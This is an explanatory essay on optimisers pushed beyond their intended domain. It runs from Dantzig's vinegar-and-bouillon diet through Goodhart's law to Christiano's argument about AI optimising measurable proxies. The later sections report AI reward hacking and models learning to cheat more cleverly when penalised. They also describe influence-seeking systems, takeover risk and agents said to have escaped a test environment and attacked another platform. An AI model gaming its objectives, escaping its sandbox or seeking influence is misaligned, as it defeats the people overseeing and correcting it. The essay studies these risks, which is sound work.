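# Optimisers used outside their intended domain, and what this does to AI objectives

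## Optimisers, objectives and the domain where they fit

An optimiser is a procedure, program or organisation that searches among options for those that score highest on an explicit measure, called its objective. Manufacturers use optimisers to plan production, and AI developers use them to train models. An optimiser is useful as long as a higher score reliably means a better result. People who have had success with one tend to try it on tasks where that no longer holds. Some AI researchers argue that AI will make this problem much worse. Others reply that people usually find a method's limits and stay within them.

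A small case from the early 1950s illustrates most of the basic ideas. George Dantzig, the American mathematician who had founded linear programming a few years earlier, let a computer plan his diet. He described the experience in *The Diet Problem* (1990).

### Dantzig's diet

Linear programming finds the best plan when a plan is a list of quantities, such as grams of each food. The planner writes down constraints that every acceptable plan must meet (at least so much protein, at most so many calories) and an objective to make as large or as small as possible. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024), a memoir of the mathematician, explains that both must be linear, which means that doubling the amount of a food doubles its calories and its contribution to the objective. In symbols, the planner looks for quantities x ≥ 0 that satisfy Ax = b and make cx as small as possible. For a cheap diet, A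 holds the nutrients in a unit of each food, b the nutrients a person needs, and c the prices. The plans that meet the constraints form a solid with flat faces, and if a best plan exists, at least one corner of the solid is a best plan. Dantzig's simplex method, which he proposed in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner for as long as the objective improves.

The first large test of the simplex method was a diet problem. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) had looked for the cheapest diet that met accepted standards for calories, protein, minerals and vitamins. He had 77 foods, nine nutritional requirements and no technique for finding a true minimum, so he worked by clever elimination and arrived at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards gave the same data to nine clerks with desk calculators. They took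 about 120 person-days to carry out the method by hand and found an optimum of $39.69.

Dantzig later moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. When his doctor told him to lose weight, he treated this as another diet problem, now with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He had no interest in saving money and thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so instead of minimising cost, he maximised the feeling of being full. He defined the fullness of a food as its weight minus the weight of the water in it. Data on over 500 foods went into RAND's IBM 701 computer. His colleague Ray Fulkerson asked if he was crazy, since people solved such models to make schedules for others to follow. Dantzig told his wife Anne to cook whatever the computer came up with, starting that evening.

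Anne called the first menu "a bit weird but conceivable", apart from its 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so every gram counted towards fullness. He decided vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The second menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit out the brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which by his account is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

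The third menu included two pounds of bran. Anne doubted he would live to reach the hospital if he ate that much and allowed him a couple of cupfuls at most, so he capped bran too. The fourth menu was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of bran. Anne lost patience and put him on a diet she devised herself, using some good ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

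The figures deserve some caution, since Dantzig wrote them down almost forty years later, but the pattern of the errors is more informative than their size. Five hundred gallons of vinegar weighs nearly two tonnes and contains about 380,000 calories. Either the data also listed vinegar with almost no calories, or the number became exaggerated as the story was retold.

### What was wrong with the menus

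Dantzig's true goal was to lose weight without going hungry or making himself ill, on food he could face eating. A true goal is what someone actually values, whether or not anyone has written it down. His objective, dry weight, was a proxy, which is an objective that people use in place of the true goal because they can measure or compute it. People used proxies long before they had computers. Before 1947, as Dantzig recalled in *Linear Programming*, military planners could not compute with a general goal, so they followed ground rules and came to confuse the rules with the goal. Asked how to win the war, a Navy man might say battleships and an Air Force general would say bombers. Dantzig counted the replacement of such rules by an explicit objective among his main achievements. It forced planners to state what they wanted, although a precisely stated objective could still be the wrong one.

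The menus failed for different reasons. Vinegar was included because its water content was entered incorrectly, and correcting the figure would have removed it. Bouillon was included because nobody had added a limit on salt, which eaters observe without thinking. The data could all have been correct, since a bouillon cube is mostly dry matter. The linear form was part of the problem with bran, because it counted bran in the second pound as just as filling and harmless as bran in the first spoonful.

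The cap on bran did not change the reason bran had scored so well, so molasses, the food with the most similar contents, replaced it. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes the general pattern, in which the highest-scoring option tends to lie at an extreme that looks bizarre to the person who wrote the objective, and the problem is hard to patch.

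An invented example with two foods shows how one wrong number can determine a whole menu. Suppose a gram of bread contains 0.6 g of dry matter and 2.5 kcal. A gram of vinegar contains 0.03 g of dry matter and 0.2 kcal, but the data list its dry matter as 1.0 g. The only constraint is a limit of 1,500 kcal, and for simplicity the menu's true value is its correct dry weight.

| Menu | Amount within 1,500 kcal | Score on the listed data | True value |
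|---|---|---|---|
| All bread | 600 g | 360 | 360 |
| All vinegar | 7,500 g | 7,500 | 225 |

The choice depends on the score per calorie, which is 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 for vinegar and 0.6 / 2.5 = 0.24 for bread. The program therefore uses every calorie on vinegar and returns 7.5 kg of it, which scores 7,500. The true value of that vinegar is 225, and bread alone would have given 360.

A smaller error would have the same effect. The optimiser chooses vinegar whenever the data list it above 0.048 g of dry matter per gram (0.24 × 0.2). An entry of 0.05 would produce the same 7.5 kg with a score of 375, which no one would find suspicious. Because the optimum lies at a corner, a small mistake can change the entire plan if it changes which corner is best.

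Capping vinegar at 100 g works well here. The remaining calories go to bread, and the true value comes to about 358, close to the best available. But the person who sets the cap has to know which food to limit. This is easy with two foods, while with 500 they have to rerun the program and check the menu again for each mistake.

### Where linear programming fits

When Dantzig first presented his method to economists and statisticians, at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. The mathematician John von Neumann answered for Dantzig. He said that Dantzig had stated his axioms, and "If you have an application that satisfies the axioms, well use it"; otherwise, don't. The axioms required each activity to use up and produce things in fixed proportions, at any scale.

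This is good advice, and it gets close to the idea of an intended domain, meaning the tasks and conditions for which someone designed the objective and in which a higher score reliably means a better result. But it leaves out whether the measured quantity tracks the goal, as the diet shows. Dry weight satisfies the axioms perfectly, since two pounds of bran has exactly twice the dry weight of one. The link between dry weight and a good diet still failed, and no axiom about proportions covers that link.

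Cottle lists production planning, scheduling and least-cost network flows among the areas where linear programming has served well. A standard example of Dantzig's shows why. Seventy people have to fill seventy jobs, and each pairing has an estimated benefit. The problem has 4,900 yes-or-no variables and 140 restrictions (one job per person, one person per job), and there are more than 10 to the power 100 possible assignments. No computer could check them all, but the simplex method finds the best one on a personal computer in a moment. This search is far stronger than any manager's, and it is fairly safe because every option that meets the restrictions is a staffing plan an office could run. A wrong estimate puts some people in the wrong jobs, but the restrictions prevent one person from being given all seventy, which would be roughly like the diet that filled its calorie allowance with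 vinegar.

Commercial use began in 1952, when Charnes, Cooper and Mellon applied the method to blending petroleum products into gasoline. Refiners who use it to minimise cost are minimising something they care about. The fuel specifications are already written down, and a laboratory can test a sample before the refiner sells the batch. Because of this testing, blending is close to a checkable task, one whose answers people can grade quickly, cheaply and objectively, as programmers do with software tests.

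Stigler's own use of the diet problem also stayed inside the domain. He wanted to know the cost of bare nutritional adequacy, so cost was the right thing to minimise. Professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because they also allowed for taste, variety and custom. As the economics blog Conversable Economist notes, Stigler added that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Dantzig, by contrast, planned to follow the diet produced by much the same kind of model.

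Dantzig's mistake did little harm because Anne could judge a menu at a glance and he could rewrite the objective overnight. Users of other optimisers can lose the ability to rewrite theirs. Lock-in is a state in which replacing a flawed objective has become impossible or prohibitively difficult.

### Optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

How far a proxy leads people astray depends partly on how hard the optimiser searches. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives one measure of this optimisation pressure, in bits. It is the base-two logarithm of one over the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser reached. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives a fraction of 2/8 and therefore 2 bits. If only one in a million outcomes ranks as high, the measure is about 20 bits.

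The measure is hard to apply outside toy cases, because somebody has to decide what the possible outcomes are and how likely each would be without an optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by replacing the simple count with a default probability, so 2 bits means the default chance of doing that well was one in four. A commenter on that post objects that the number now depends heavily on the surroundings, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. That seems right, and it makes comparisons between different optimisers on different tasks doubtful. The measure does work for one task with a fixed set of options. A cook who picks the most filling of sixteen ordinary suppers applies at most 4 bits. A program that finds the best combination of 500 foods applies far more, and it can reach menus that no cook would have considered.

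The cook can get away with a rough proxy. For AI systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal version of the reason. It defines a proxy relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of acting. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Anywhere else the two may differ by any amount. Optimisation has failed if its result earns less true reward than the base policy did, so a disappointing result that earns at least as much does not count as a failure.

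One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a simulated road on which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is to keep total commuting time low, but a designer might reward average speed instead. Under the base policy, a common model of human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. In Dantzig's case, the meals people actually cook correspond to the base policy. Among those meals, the ones with more dry matter are probably more filling, and no rule against 200 bouillon cubes is needed.

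Over-optimisation means raising a proxy past the point where doing so begins to harm the true goal. A cupful of bran helps a hungry dieter, for example, but two pounds would make him ill. The invented vinegar menu is worse, because every calorie moved from bread to vinegar, even the first, lowers the true value. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when an AI system scores well on a training or test objective in a way its designers did not intend.

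All of this falls under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the general form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. In the regressional kind, the proxy is imperfect, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes outside the range where the correlation holds, as happened to Dantzig. The causal kind arises when someone changes the measure without changing what used to drive it, and the adversarial kind when other people exploit the measure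 for their own ends. The damage depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors do little harm, while errors with heavy enough tails can make the best-scoring options worse than slightly lower-scoring ones.

### Overextension and the failures that resemble it

Overextension means using an optimiser on tasks, or at a strength, outside its intended domain. Dantzig did both when he applied a method used for costs to the feeling of fullness, and searched exhaustively over nutritional standards that were meant only to guide people with ordinary eating habits.

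Other failures can look like overextension from the outside but need different repairs. Some of the distinctions between them come from statistics. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes a trained model's failure to meet its objective from misspecification, where the objective itself differs from what the developer intended. A model can fall short of its objective because the search stopped early (optimisation error), because its training data differ from the world it will be used in (estimation error), or because no model of that type could do the job (approximation error). Overextension is mainly a form of misspecification, though the same objective may have been a good one in its old domain.

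A weak optimiser has the right objective but searches badly. Stigler's diet cost 24 cents a year more than the true minimum, an error of 0.6% that the simplex method eliminated. More search improves a weak optimiser's results but tends to worsen an overextended one's, so people can test which kind they have if they can vary the strength of the search and judge the results themselves.

Distribution shift is a change in the data a system receives while its task and objective stay the same. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, uses a model trained on records from 2018 to predict which chronic patients are likely to end up in hospital, so that nurses can follow them up first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit switched to a new kit for one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, in March 2023, and the values entering the model began to drift. Clalit's monitoring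 system detected the drift in the middle of that year. Predicting hospital admissions remained just as sensible an aim after the switch, so the remedy is to recalibrate or retrain the model.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from overextension, because in both cases a capable system does something unwanted in a new setting. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it only for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go right, so it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

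It helps to ask whether perfect pursuit of the stated objective would have been good in the new setting. In CoinRun it would have been, because an agent that truly maximised the reward would have fetched the coin. With Dantzig's diet, perfect pursuit was the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that a system can acquire an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one, so a better objective does not guarantee that the system will learn the desired goal. The undesired goal may also come from earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, in many cases one target after another, and found that what an agent had learned to value in the first stage often persisted after the second.

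In deliberate misuse, the optimiser is given the objective its owner intends. Suppose a manufacturer of bouillon cubes commissions a diet program to sell as many cubes as possible to people who believe it will make them healthy. The program returns 200 cubes a day. Dantzig got the same menu by accident, but here it meets the manufacturer's goal and harms the customers. The manufacturer has no interest in correcting the data or adding a constraint, so the remedy has to come from somebody else, such as a regulator or a court.

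## The argument from easy-to-measure goals

An optimiser can do great harm that nobody wants. In Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an American AI alignment researcher, described one way this could happen. In his scenario, well-meaning institutions hand more and more of their work to AI systems that optimise for measurable proxies, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. He doubted that an AI catastrophe would come from a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

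### What trial and error can reach

Christiano gives the example of trying to get Bob to vote for Alice. One method is to try different ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Another is to build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods suit any goal that people can easily measure over a short period. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants, is different because no result arrives in time to show whether the advice was good. The adviser therefore has to understand why the advice would lead to a good outcome.

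If one of a campaign's two chatbot scripts wins over 52 voters in a hundred and the other wins over 50, the campaign needs about 10,000 conversations per script to detect the difference reliably, by a common rule of thumb for sample sizes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so the campaign could identify the better script within a week or two and then test another pair. A civic group comparing two ways of helping voters choose well would have to wait for the winner to govern, and then guess what the loser would have done.

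Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

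Most of these measurable goals are adequate proxies when people pursue them with ordinary effort. Reported crime, for example, tends to fall when crime does. Persuasion is a slightly odd case, because few people would use it as a proxy for helping someone find the truth. The two are more like competing aims that a person could have in the same conversation.

Institutions favoured measurable goals long before AI. Christiano claims that machine learning will make these goals even easier to pursue relative to others, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search vast spaces of possible actions. A company's profit is a proxy for the value it delivers to consumers, and he expects that under enough optimisation, profit will come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported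 sense of security, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. If investors wanted their money to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking it had.

Police forces have already done a milder version of this without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, which also influences officers' pay and promotion. It made cities much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crimes to improve the figures. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. Clarke thinks the pressure may have left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. That is hard to establish because cities introduced other successful changes at the same time, but misreporting on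 that scale is a clear case of a measure no longer tracking its target.

Christiano expects people to cope for a while much as Dantzig did, by spotting faults, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. As the systems become more complex, he expects these repairs to become too difficult for unaided human reasoning, so that people turn to trial and error to find them. But trial and error also needs a measurable objective, so the same problem arises again in choosing the repairs. Meanwhile people really do get richer, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

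### Five premises and the evidence for them

Clarke, who spent about 70 hours trying to pin the argument down, thought the essay was thin on why the damage would be permanent. His summary of Part I has five steps:

1. People find it easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, unless researchers find a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what people want.
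3. People design measurable proxies for what they care about and deploy AI systems across society to optimise them.
4. People give these systems more and more influence, until the systems running law enforcement, for example, may be making all the decisions.
5. The proxies come apart from the true goals, but by then people can no longer take the influence back.

Human institutions provide evidence about the claim that measurable goals are easier to pursue. Besides CompStat, Clarke cites the pressure on academics to publish. This pressure has made some research less valuable, but much important work continues and no clearly better system is available. So a poor proxy can still do more good than harm for a long time.

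To show that machine learning widens the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals, researchers would have to track the same systems on one goal of each kind, such as persuading people and informing them. Fast progress on measurable goals is not enough by itself, because progress on the others might be just as fast but harder to see.

It is easier to check whether people deploy proxies, since someone can look at which systems an organisation uses and what score they optimise. Clarke gives the example of predictive policing, arguing that US police departments keep using algorithms biased against people of colour because the algorithms are cheap and help them meet crime targets. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned this in a comment, arguing that people might choose the algorithm even after careful thought if the alternative is more crime, higher costs and human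 bias. Anyone citing an organisation's use of a flawed proxy as evidence therefore also needs to compare the proxy with whatever it replaced.

Influence is harder to observe. Two signs would be how often people overrule a system and how much they would lose by switching it off. On Clarke's reading, the scenario requires AI to be responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. No society has run that way, so today's systems provide only indirect evidence.

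The final step is about the order of two events, and the conclusion depends on that order.

Every earlier step of the argument can be true and lead only to a series of damaging mistakes, if the proxies fail visibly while people can still replace them. Some critics expect this because users of earlier methods usually found the limits and stopped. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued similarly that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as click-maximising manipulation on Facebook. The most useful evidence would be how long flawed systems run before people notice the flaws, and how long people then take to replace them. Clarke suggests several mechanisms that could delay replacement, including competition and dependence on the systems.

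It is also unclear how bad the final state would be. Clarke describes possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, but where people still achieve far less than they could have.

The argument does not require hostile systems, a sudden jump in capability or ignorance of the problem, all of which people often associate with AI risk. Christiano said in the comments that developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, and that he was imagining cases in which people try to make AI safe and fail. He assumes reasonably broad deployment, although he thinks faster progress makes the problem worse. He also expects many people to sense that something has gone wrong and to push for reform, while states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

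The AI systems in Part I of the essay only pursue the proxies that people gave them, and they cause harm by achieving those proxies. Part II concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, perform well in training because this wins them influence, and stop cooperating once cooperating no longer helps them gain influence.

### Testing the persuasion example

Researchers have now measured AI persuasion in detail. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The shifts relative to that group were:

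| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. In a separate experiment on giving, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

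The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

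This only partly matches Christiano's mechanism. He imagined a search through many strategies, guided by what works on Bob. Hackenburg and colleagues instead told general-purpose models to provide information, a strategy that earlier research had found to work best. But their results show why a persuasion score is a poor guide to truth. Training a model only to shift opinions would do little to discourage false claims. CBS News cites a similar warning from a study in *Science*, which found that chatbots' claims become less accurate the harder they try to persuade. Facts, or claims that look like facts, are still important for persuasion. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that bots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

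When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Survey experiments on AI persuasion also depend on people agreeing to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey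 experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an attempt to persuade them.

Real campaigns have run into the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But when the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts for its AI agents, it got about 35,000 conversations, roughly one for every 86 texts, according to CBS News. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments and found none. He sees this as a reason to doubt that AI progress on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that are hard to evaluate.

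These results suggest that the easy-to-measure goal in Christiano's argument is narrower than "persuading Bob" and more like changing the number Bob gives at the end of a chat he agreed to have. Changing how a population votes is harder to measure, and so far AI appears much worse at it. This fits a gap between measurable goals and the rest, but it counts against the idea that optimisers are already manipulating the public on a large scale. The field experiment does not show what a company could achieve by training a chatbot on its users' later opinions, which would be closer to the optimisation Christiano had in mind.

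There is less evidence about the other half of the pair, AI that helps people reach true beliefs. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues felt they had learned more from the unrestricted AI than from the slowed-down version. But inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as accurate ones, which closely matches Christiano's contrast between reducing uncertainty and increasing knowledge. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so whether AI leaves people better informed may depend heavily on who builds and deploys it.

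When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a conversation improved someone's beliefs. In an experiment with quiz and forecasting questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid humans, whether it argued truthfully or deceptively, and this affected how much the quiz takers earned. A developer could train a model to raise these earnings, so part of helping people find the truth is measurable. The difficulty remains for questions like Bob's, which have no answer key.

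### Other gaps in what machine learning can do

One critic of Part I asked why measurability deserves special attention, since machine learning is uneven in many ways. For example, it does better where huge datasets exist. A country's GDP provides at most a few hundred data points, so machine learning might advance microeconomics much faster than macroeconomics. It has also been relatively weak at learning cause and effect. The critic suspected that for any such weakness, someone could describe a way for uneven progress to end badly.

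Shah replied that he expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses eventually. He found the point about datasets somewhat convincing, but thought it would become less important as models learned from unlabelled data. He also expected models to learn to do what people mean instead of what they measure, though he thought this weakness was the most likely to remain.

Another reason to single out measurability, which holds even if the other gaps stay open, is that a bad proxy can raise a system's score and encourage people to rely on it more. Most weaknesses lower the score and so discourage reliance. For example, users can see when a forecasting model with too little data makes bad forecasts, but a police system that suppresses complaints appears to be doing well.

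Some economists now see the choice of measures as the main problem with frontier AI. In his Korea Times column *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu blames cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy on training that relentlessly optimises for things like user approval, engagement and benchmark results. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models will escape human control. He proposes using AI for narrow applications with carefully calibrated measures, which amounts to keeping each optimiser within its intended domain.

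### Christiano's view in 2026

Christiano has come to a much more alarming conclusion. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which contains his Hinton Lectures of 9 to 11 November 2026 and an introduction. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody, including a US president, can stop them. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

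He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, and his own have varied. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

His explanation still begins with measurable objectives. He argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When trainers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He fears that the models could eventually see the people who restrict them as obstacles.

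Christiano's main example is an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a shared channel and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

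Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. That seems right about the basic dynamics, but the emphasis has changed since the 2019 essay. Part I of the essay described a slow loss of control to systems that were not hostile, and left conflict with AI mostly to Part II. In the lectures, the pursuit of high scores leads to the conflict. Christiano is also more pessimistic now. In the comments on the 2019 essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He now sees meaningful risk even within the next six to twelve months.

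Christiano has made one part of the original argument more concrete. In 2019 he predicted that correcting the proxies would become too hard for human reasoning. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that, in an interview before the lectures, he said people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. He also expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method he helped to invent, to break down at some point. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they need to.

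## Why a successful method spreads to new tasks

Christiano's argument assumes that people will keep giving optimisers new tasks, including tasks for which the available objectives are poor. People do this for several reasons, some of them sensible. The reasons matter because some no longer hold once the method fails, while others keep people using it.

### Habit and training

In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote that a small boy with a hammer will find that "everything he encounters needs pounding", which he called the law of the instrument. The psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the better-known version, about hammers and nails, in 1966, and remembered an automatic car wash that cleaned cars well but washed anything else that got into it as if it were a car.

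Kaplan was mainly thinking of scientists, who in his view tend to formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they already have. This goes further than picking the wrong tool, because it changes the task. An analyst who knows how to maximise a number and has to improve a school may start by equating the school's quality with its test scores, which makes the method seem to fit perfectly.

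Warren Buffett complained in 1984 that academics studied financial markets with inappropriate mathematics because the data were there and they had worked hard to learn the skills. That is one investor's opinion, but there is better evidence that using a tool leads to more use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes three studies, with 2,691 participants in total, of how people decide whether to use a chatbot. In one study, the researchers randomly assigned people to do tasks with AI or alone. Those who used AI became worse at judging how much time it saves, and they went on to use it more.

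### Solutions in search of problems

In an organisation, the person who picks the method is often not the person who has the problem. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations with unclear goals, poorly understood procedures and members who drift in and out of decisions. Its main example is universities. In these organisations, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a choice arrive more or less independently. Each choice, such as a budget decision, works like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, so the result depends heavily on timing.

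On this view, a solution is somebody's product, and it may exist before the problem does. Cohen and colleagues called the computer "an answer actively looking for a question", though in practice its sellers and enthusiasts look for problems it could solve.

They turned part of the theory into a simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems, over twenty periods. Each problem attached to a choice adds to the energy people must spend before they can make that choice. With a moderate workload, each problem adds 2.2 units, and the decision makers together supply 3.3 usable units per period. People and problems move to whichever choice open to them seems closest to completion.

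A choice with two problems attached needs 4.4 units, which takes everyone's attention for two periods. But if both problems move to another choice first, the organisation makes the decision without solving either one. Cohen and colleagues call this "flight". In "oversight", people make a choice quickly, before any problem is attached to it. "Resolution" is the only one of the three in which a decision solves problems.

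Across 324 runs with different workloads and structures, the simulated organisations on average made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only about 40% of choices resolved any problems.

These numbers show how an organisation can be decisive yet solve few problems. They do not test the idea that people start with a solution and then look for problems to apply it to, because the simulation reduces all solutions to a single number, the share of people's energy that produces results. That idea rests on the university case studies behind the model. Still, it describes a recognisable way to adopt AI, in which a department buys a system because the budget round is closing and nobody later asks which problem it solved. The model itself has also been applied to new problems. Lomi and Harrison collected such applications in *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational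 Choice*, and the model's three inventors subtitled their own contribution "A Solution that Still Attracts Problems".

### The cost of a better fit

Dantzig found that his method for planning military logistics worked elsewhere with hardly any changes. In an interview quoted in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, he recalled that one only had to "change the names of the columns and the rows" to plan an economy or a factory. Designing a new method for those tasks would have meant starting from scratch.

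This can favour a tool that fits badly. Suppose a city owns a program that plans routes for its rubbish trucks by minimising driving time, and needs to plan home visits by care workers. Adapting the program costs $5,000, but the adapted version sends clients a different carer each day, and the resulting complaints and repeat visits cost $20,000 a year. A program designed for home care would avoid these yearly costs but would cost $120,000 to build.

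| Years in use | Total cost of adapted program | Total cost of purpose-built program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $120,000 |
| 4 | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| 6 | $125,000 | $120,000 |

The adapted program is cheaper for almost six years. If the city replaces its software every four years, it is right to choose the worse-fitting tool, provided these are all the costs. But suppose the constant changes of carer also do $30,000 of unrecorded harm a year, for example because no one knows a client well enough to notice that she is becoming ill. The adapted program then costs $205,000 over four years, of which only $85,000 appears in the city's accounts.

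Adapting a general-purpose AI model may take only a written instruction, so the gap in upfront cost can be much larger. The Ideas Letter also cites the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who argued in 2013 that the availability of cheap digital fixes influences what people think needs fixing. If so, low cost strengthens the habit Kaplan described.

### Competition and the consultants

Competition can push people to use a method they doubt. If rivals who use it do better on the measures that employers or customers look at, refusing to use it becomes a disadvantage. A 2023 experiment shows how this can happen even when the method gives worse answers.

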